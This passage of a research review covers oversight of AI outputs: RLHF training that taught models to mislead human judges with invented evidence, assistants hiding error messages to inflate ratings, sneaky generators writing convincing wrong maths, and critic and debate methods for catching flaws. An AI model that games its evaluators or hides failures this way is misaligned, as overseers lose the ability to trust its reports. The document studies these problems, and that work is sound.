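Approval of the generator's work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while its correctness barely improved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

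After training, the generator's wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained generator's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, though the untrained generator's programs typically failed the judge's first test.

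When Wen and colleagues rewarded the generator for actual correctness instead, its work improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### The dispute over that experiment

The most serious objection comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who found problems in the experiment's code while trying to build on it. They report them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut passages to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, the shortened text was not enough to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The checker that supplied the reward never saw the passage. Because the generator usually couldn't find the right answer and the checker couldn't have recognised it, training could reward only persuasive arguments.

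Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. With the original set-up, accuracy again stayed near 50%, and the trained generator answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They next switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both the generator and the checker the full passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

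Cutting the passages was only part of the explanation. When the team shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, the generator learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that many developers shorten texts in training because long ones take too much computing power. They had withheld the passage from the checker to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

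Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands. They also accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But given their results, the original experiment shows what can happen when a model can't produce the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading when they could earn the reward by being right. The conditions are much the same when a generator works on a proof beyond its ability and the checker can't follow the proof.

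### When judges see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when judges see only part of what a model did. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log is blank, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure, and has to estimate how likely each is.

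In an invented example, a working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. When the log is blank, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values a blank log at −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
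| Installs and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the judge's ratings would teach the assistant to hide errors, even though the judge rates every log sensibly given what the log shows. To prevent this, the judge would have to believe that more than five in six blank logs came from hidden failures.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which what happened fully determines what the judge sees. It follows from a simple identity:

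value to the judge = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not the best behaviour, the judge must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", and hiding errors is an example. They call the reduction in underestimation "overjustification" when it lowers the behaviour's true value. For instance, an assistant might fill the log with details that nobody wants to read, because a suspicious judge would otherwise assume that it had done nothing.

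A judge who reads every line of a proof may still see only part of the argument. If a generator writes that the remaining case follows "by a similar argument", the judge has to guess whether it does. If the judge usually accepts such claims, the generator has an incentive to leave out cases it couldn't prove, whereas a judge who usually rejects them gives it an incentive to spell out routine algebra at length.

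A developer who knows what judges believe can correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations with an artificial judge. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, but training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. The correction can work only in some cases. In the example with hidden errors, judges who valued the outcomes quite differently could give the same feedback, so a developer could not tell from any amount of it which values were right. In another of the paper's examples, a developer can work out the values from the feedback, even though a successful installation and a skipped one leave the same log. The correction also requires knowing the judge's beliefs, and a developer could at best estimate those of real people.

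### When students outperform flawed supervisors

So far it may seem that a checker can never be better than its labels. Experiments at OpenAI showed that it can. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human judge. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on the result. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two the weak labels had closed:

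gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, then the student trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. When student and supervisor were furthest apart, this raised the median recovery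 from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The proposed explanation is that a large model has already learned much of what it needs in earlier training, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. A supervisor's scattered mistakes are hard to predict, so the student learns the task more easily than the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

The result was much weaker on the task most like training a checker on human judgement. When students learned to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues could not explain why students did so much worse on this task than on the language questions.

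They also saw students pick up errors during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it required correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of simple image-recognition networks. Given plenty of data, the student first corrects the supervisor's errors, but further training can then make the student worse.

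A later paper, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), analyses which errors a student inherits when its predictions depend linearly on its labels. Such a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The supervisors' accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which of them a student should learn from.

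Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors with one another can't reveal an error they all share, however much unlabelled data is available. Agreement rates between experts have the same limitation. In Li and Cai's setting, a few correct labels can supply the missing information, if someone can provide them.

Biased labels are especially worrying because a model can easily learn the bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines supervisors that rely on misleading cues, as the "triangle" rule does, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident. This can help only if the student's confidence tracks the truth better than the labels do. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to predict which of a supervisor's labels are right, and notes that confident wrong labels can make a student's training fail entirely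 when the new examples differ from those the supervisor learned from.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that a student model gains more when its supervisor has knowledge the student lacks. It also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which makes it harder to find a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's.

People may be worse supervisors than small models in one respect, because a student may find their errors easier to imitate. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so Burns and colleagues expect future models to be good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. Their own experiments used small models as supervisors and measured only how accurately the finished student judged. They left open whether the student would stay accurate once a generator was trained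 to score well with it.

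## Can models be trained to write reasoning that people can check?

A developer can try to make a model's work easier to judge instead of looking for better judges. PRM800K's labelling rules encouraged this by counting unclear steps as bad. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to do it without human labels, by training a generator to write solutions that a much smaller model could check.

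The team, at OpenAI, first tested what happens without such training by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to school maths problems. The model solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on this model's work as on the work of less heavily trained versions, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are where a developer most needs a judge.

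The longer text may have caused some of the extra errors, because judges who ran out of time had to guess. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning of the methods it compared. But that reasoning scored only 2.1 points below the untrained model's, on a scale where the better methods scored about 94, and a model gave the scores.

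### How the game works

The remedy adapts an idea from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In Kirchner's version, a generator's work is checkable if two conditions hold:

- **completeness:** the generator solves every problem correctly, and the checker accepts its solutions
- **soundness:** the checker rejects every wrong solution that any generator of the same kind could write

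Neural networks can't meet these conditions perfectly, so the team trained towards them. One generator plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the checker accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that the checker accepts. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator writes solutions, and a program labels each one right or wrong by its final answer.
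2. A checker with about a thousandth of the generator's computing power in pretraining learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. For each pair, training raises log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where V is the checker's score and σ converts the difference into a probability.
3. The generator practises both roles against this checker, on a separate set of problems, until its sneaky solutions score as high as its correct helpful ones.
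4. The new solutions join the training data for the next checker. Both models then restart from their original state, so only the data changes between rounds.

In step 3, the generator writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
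- −V′, if V′ is positive but the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

In one of OpenAI's example problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is therefore 9 and her father is 45. The table applies the reward rule to four possible solutions, using invented scores that average 0.2.

| Solution | Answer | Score | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
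|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and right | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Right but muddled | 45 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Clear, but says 5 × 9 = 36 | 36 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Adds the numbers, 5 + 3 + 3 | 11 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, the generator learns to write more solutions like the third. The false multiplication comes from a real sneaky solution in round 1. Solutions like it enter the next checker's training data labelled "wrong", so the same trick gets less reward and the generator has to find another. By round 3, a sneaky solution to this problem gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, which made the father 75.

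In the helpful role, the muddled but correct solution gets a lower reward than the clear but wrong one. The team accepted this departure from their theory because it made training work better. They also tried a rule that put correctness first, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness didn't match its role and gave the rest the checker's score. Under that rule, the helpful and sneaky solutions kept distinct styles, even in later rounds. The team suspects that the checker could tell them apart by style without learning much about correctness, much as a checker can exploit the word "triangle".

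The checker's size matters too. A checker with a ten-thousandth of the generator's computing power was too weak, and the generator produced repetitive nonsense. A checker as large as the generator didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poor training settings caused either result.

To test the checkers, the team trained new sneaky generators against them. The standard checker stayed vulnerable until round 4, while one ten times larger withstood every attack after the first round, for up to 8,000 training steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee against every possible prover from a low average error. Soundness requires the guarantee, and surviving a few attacks of limited length can't establish it.

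### What the human judges found

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions to GSM8K test problems. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Right and wrong solutions were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. Pay depended on completing the work, not on accuracy, and the contractors weren't told which of their verdicts were correct. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. It also left out problems that a generator always solved or always failed, about a third in each round.

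The judges became more accurate on the helpful solutions from round to round, and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those the generator wrote before reinforcement learning, though the generator now solved substantially more problems. The game therefore preserved but didn't improve the generator's initial clarity, which it had learned partly from human-written derivations.

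The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that human accuracy on them fell over training, but this comes from a pilot study they call "potentially flawed". Ten judges had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice could have raised their accuracy and fatigue could have lowered it, so the change may have little to do with the solutions. GPT-4 rated the average passage in a wrong solution as more valid in later rounds but still rated the worst passage as plainly faulty, which suggests that the flaws became more localised.

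### Training without expert labels

The checker was trained on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, and no expert did any of the labelling. Such labels miss bad reasoning behind a right answer and limit the method to problems with an answer key. Without a key, a developer can't tell which solutions suit which role. For proofs, an expert or some other trusted check would have to supply the labels.

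Rewarding the generator only for the checker's approval would bring back the incentive to persuade seen in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Kirchner's team tried a version of this, but their checker still learned from known answers between rounds. The checker generally became harder to fool, but the human judges' accuracy in the flawed pilot did not change significantly.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that a generator trained on problems with known answers will write just as clearly on problems without them. They trained on only one dataset, so their experiments don't test this.

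### The accuracy cost and the separate rewriter

The helpful generator's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the generator trained solely for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that it may arise because the model has to work out the answer and justify it to a reader in the same text. A second model could instead turn rough working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

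They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small checker would accept them, while keeping the solver's answer. In a sneaky role, the rewriter also saw the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and rewriter and 1.5 billion for the checker. They measured accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems:

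| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with rewriter | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the original game | 22.3% |

The rewriter kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was bound to match the solver's. The result shows that the rewriter copies answers reliably, but it is little evidence of how easy its solutions are to check. The 22.3% is also a poor guide to how much accuracy models usually lose when they are trained to write legibly. Kim and Lee stopped that training after four rounds, and note that the model could not reason before writing its solution, which may be another main cause of its low score.

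They did not test the rewritten solutions on people, though they describe them as generally shorter and better structured. One of their examples shows why that may not be enough to make a solution easy to check. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. By round 8, the helpful rewriter stated that 42 books were borrowed on the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 on the second, then gave the answer as 168. It left out the addition, 42 + 126, although its instructions prohibited logical leaps. The sneaky rewriter showed the same two steps and answered 126. A reader can tell which solution is right only by working out the missing step.

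A faithful rewriter must also keep the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total in this test. In Kim and Lee's theory, the rewriter gets more reward for making any of the solver's answers convincing, right or wrong, and the checker has to catch the wrong ones. Their practical reward penalises wrong solutions that score above the batch average, but always penalises those below it more. The rewriter therefore does better by making even a wrong solution slightly more convincing than average.

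People seem to prefer a rewritten account of a model's reasoning to the original. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated several versions of the reasoning behind answers to questions about the timing of events. When asked whether they could follow each step, participants gave the original reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model 3.46 out of 5, a summary by another model 4.54, and an explanation written afterwards 4.28. Yet R1's original reasoning was the best training material for three of the four smaller models tested. This supports letting a model reason in whatever form works best and explain itself separately. But the participants only rated the texts and didn't look for errors, so the study can't show whether a summary helps readers catch mistakes or hides them.

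### Can a clear style hide an error?

Better presentation can help people check reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to GSM8K problems, with no time limit. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats, three of them interactive. The interactive formats also had a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each quantity.

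| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on verdicts, more than any of the groups. The last column is better evidence, because a student who rejects everything still has to find the error. On that measure, students given the diagram scored 19 percentage points higher than those given plain text. The error was the same in every format, so the study measures the effect of layout when nobody is trying to hide anything.

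One of a sneaky generator's late solutions hides a division error. In the problem, two people need to paint 1,150 square feet and share the cost equally. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution explains each stage in full sentences, but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person pays $75. The checker gave this solution a high score. Although the layout would make the division easier to check, it would also reassure readers who didn't check it.

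Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured which flaws people notice. They planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral scenarios, each with an image, and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained a mistake. Each person judged one example.

| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
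| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to spot, and also the most common in the reasoning that Park's team collected from six models. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, and moral judgements differ from mathematics. Still, Kim and Lee's rewriter also removed a step, and its small checker evidently accepted the reasoning without it.

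People were also less likely to report errors when the wording was confident. They reported errors in 40.5% of examples with phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47.0% with neutral wording. These figures appear to include examples without flaws, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for missing steps.

Missing steps were also the hardest errors for models acting as checkers to detect. Asking one model specifically about missing steps raised its detection rate from 31% to 90%, but it then reported errors in half of the flawless examples.

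### From small checkers to expert readers

Kirchner's judges were weak because they were short of time, and could have solved every problem themselves in a few minutes. An expert reading research may also lack the knowledge to confirm a step, and a study of small models suggests that clear writing helps much less in that case.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful the reasoning of 12 open models was to weaker ones. They cut each piece of reasoning off at various points, had a weaker model finish the problem, and recorded how often it got the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but only weakly (correlation −0.39). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate but ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

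The team then asked small models to judge whether solutions were correct. On the MATH problems, the more useful a model's reasoning was by this measure, the more often a small checker was right when it called a solution wrong. The rank correlation was 0.90 for errors the team planted and 0.87 for errors the models made themselves. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the correlation disappeared or reversed once the team accounted for length. Roytburg and colleagues say this is because a checker can recalculate a sum from what is on the page, but can't work out a scientific fact it doesn't know. The same presumably applies to a human expert who meets an unfamiliar theorem, though the study didn't test people.

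Training a generator against ordinary checkers would do little to encourage this kind of legibility either. Among correct solutions, scores from three existing checkers had almost no relation to how useful the reasoning was to a weaker model.

Legibility has become a practical problem in research mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of millions of lines of Lean code, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it is correct. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Alpöge said, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway". Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but cannot follow why.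 An argument in ordinary prose can't be verified by a program in this way, so its legibility also affects whether anyone can trust it.

Length is part of the difficulty. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI agents write much longer proofs than people do and rarely find the reorganisation that would make them readable. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs also reached further back for the results they cited, with an average distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3 in human proofs. Research on older machine-generated proofs suggests that this makes them harder to read, though the comparison of AI and human proofs didn't test readers. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports a more optimistic view, that AI proofs are badly written rather than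 unreadable and that this is a "temporary annoyance".

Better prose could also make it harder for experts with limited time to know which steps of a proof to check most carefully. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that its hard steps look as easy as its routine ones. Awkward passages in human proofs sometimes show where the difficulty lies, but training a generator to satisfy a small checker does not reward it for keeping them.

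## Does help from AI make human judges more accurate?

Another way to improve labels is to give the judge a helper, usually a model that lists possible problems for the judge to confirm or dismiss. Confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding it, so even an unreliable helper could be useful. Some studies measure how many flaws judges find with this help, and others measure how often their final verdict is right. Results are much better on the first measure.

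### Model-written criticisms of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), describes the first test of this idea. Labellers were given summaries that each answered a question about a story or article, and they listed as many flaws in each summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore.

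Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, an honest summary and a misleading one with a deliberately hidden flaw. In one story, soldiers took away a girl's father, but the misleading summary said they took her mother. The person who hid the flaw then checked whether labellers had found it and which of their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
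|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last row suggests that labellers who saw eight complaints didn't simply accept them all. Even so, the number of invalid criticisms per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, because labellers made more criticisms of every kind. The extra invalid criticisms do little harm to a summary, but they would lead a judge who rejects a proof over a single supposed gap to reject more correct proofs.

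Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries without AI help and 78% with it. Many of the extra flaws were minor. Saunders and colleagues also found that models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to name the flaw. The gap between detecting flaws and naming them did not clearly close in larger models.

### Training a checker on planted bugs

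Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a checker called CriticGPT to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. People struggle to rate a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the code, so the team had contractors plant the bugs:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractor also checks that an existing model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
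2. The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether a critique names the planted bug, misses other serious problems, makes trivial complaints or invents bugs, and how good it is overall.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains CriticGPT, with a second model predicting the overall ratings.
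4. In use, CriticGPT produces 28 candidate critiques, and a program picks one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage of code it comments on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints.

A rater who doesn't know of a bug in the code has to work out whether each obscure complaint is true and whether the critique has missed something worse. Many unaltered programs have no serious bug. When raters had a description of a planted bug, they agreed much more often about which of two critiques was better. Checkers trained only on critiques of unaltered code did far worse, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements made the predicted ratings less reliable. Known flaws are also useful for testing checkers.

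The drawback is that contractors don't plant the same bugs that models make. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones.

For comparison, contractors reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task and could run the code. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs.

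One of the paper's examples shows an error that is easy to miss. A program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked that the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass.

The team also used errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. A person had already caught each of these, so they were easier for people to find than the planted bugs. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to one written by a contractor 62.8% of the time. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critique, raters preferred the result to an unaided contractor's critique 60.4% of the time.

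The contractors improved these critiques mostly by removing CriticGPT's comments, and less often by adding their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than in critiques contractors wrote alone. DeepSeek's meta-verification later used a model for a similar job, detecting invented flaws.

### The answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. If CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

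The rise from 6% to 24% may overstate the improvement, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover all answers. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, no more than reviewers found without it. The paper doesn't report how many answers CriticGPT flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect complaints. The result does support using critiques to choose which answers to review again.

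### Finding flaws and reaching the right verdict

Both OpenAI teams tried to measure whether critiques improve verdicts, and both report disappointing results in their appendices. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to choose the better of two answers, and used the combined choices of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques written by people made a single judge's choices significantly more accurate. The improvement from critiques written by the model was too small to distinguish from noise.

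McAleese and colleagues had a firmer standard, because they used programming-contest problems with tests that showed whether a program worked. Contractors saw two programs, only one of which passed the tests, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working one and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The team thinks this happened because far more computation went into the programs than into the critiques. ChatGPT had to make many attempts at each problem before one passed, while an early version of the checker wrote only one critique per program and couldn't find the bugs. If a checker finds nothing in the broken program and invents a fault in the working one, its critiques can lead the judge to choose the broken one. The result dates from 2024, and more computation or a stronger checker might change it. But the problem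 is likely to recur wherever a developer uses a lot of computation to find a convincing solution and little to check it.

### Help for the judges of the Open Proof Corpus

The judges who labelled the Open Proof Corpus had similar help. After they had marked several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them summaries in which o4-mini listed possible gaps in a proof without giving a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them significantly faster and better at detecting errors.

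To test for bias, the team compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias, but the evidence is weak. If the first period covered 400 proofs and o4-mini agreed with the judges on 84% of them, the margin of error on that figure alone is about 3.6 percentage points. The comparison could therefore have missed an effect in which the summaries led judges to repeat o4-mini's mistakes on 3% of proofs, which is large relative to an estimated error rate of 5%.

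The proofs also changed over time, because the team adjusted the difficulty of the problems and replaced one of the generators. If later proofs were harder to judge, agreement would have fallen, which could have hidden a rise caused by the summaries.

The unchanged agreement is also hard to reconcile with the judges' own reports. If o4-mini's summaries had helped them catch real errors, their verdicts should have matched o4-mini's more often, so the result is about as much evidence against a benefit as against bias. Showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have tested both better. The team did withhold the summaries in the best-of-N experiments, where o4-mini had chosen the proofs.

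### Debate between two models

A critique only argues against an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, so each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about short stories they had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 in place of the humans, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate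 and 80% with consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found in a similar experiment that better AI debaters did help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. When models were the judges, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

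In both experiments, the judge's main difficulty was not having the text, and a program guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. A judge of a proof can see every line but may not understand it, and quotations don't help with understanding. Results are less clear when debaters have no hidden text to quote from. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell slightly after consultancy.

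In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started low partly because the team had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to reliably distinguish 57.6% from the 50% that guessing would give. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it didn't make these judges reliable. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or otherwise, may help more, since the best weighted vote reached 65.3%.

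### Letting the judge choose the checks

A judge can also question a single model about its argument and check the details it supplies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, analyses this approach and allows for human error in the checks. The judge accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails.

In a simplified version, let s be the highest chance that a check fails to expose a false claim, and e the chance that the judge carries out a check wrongly. If the model always answers adequately and the judge requires k successful checks, then

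chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (s + e)ᵏ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (1 − e)ᵏ

Some mathematical claims have checks with a known s. To test whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a judge can pick a random column x of 0s and 1s and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so s = 0.5. The bounds are then:

| Successful checks required | False claims accepted if e = 1% | True claims accepted if e = 1% | False claims accepted if e = 5% | True claims accepted if e = 5% |
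|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 51% | at least 99% | at most 55% | at least 95% |
| 5 | at most 3.5% | at least 95% | at most 5.0% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.1% | at least 90% | at most 0.3% | at least 60% |

More checks reduce false acceptances but give the judge more chances to reject a true claim by mistake, so a careless judge can't fix the problem just by checking more. Several small checks can still work better than one large one if each is easy enough to reduce e, the judge's error rate per check.

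The method is much less useful when an error is in only one place. If one line of a 60-line proof is wrong, checking a random line has a 1 in 60 chance of finding it. Catching it with 95% probability would take almost 180 random checks, about three times as many as checking every line once. The judge would also have to recognise the error when they saw it. The paper's simulations used only models, so they don't show how often people make mistakes when checking.

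### When the helper misses an error

Suppose a judge working alone finds 40% of flaws and a helper finds 60%. If the judge still searches as thoroughly with help, and the two miss flaws independently, the pair finds 76%. If the judge only reviews the helper's list, the pair finds at most 60%. If the helper finds only 30%, a judge who relies on its list finds at most 30%, which is less than the 40% they would find alone.

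The closest test of whether AI help makes experts more accurate is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a review written by a model. Those given the model's review focused on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found a larger number of minor problems than developers working alone, but not a larger number of serious ones.

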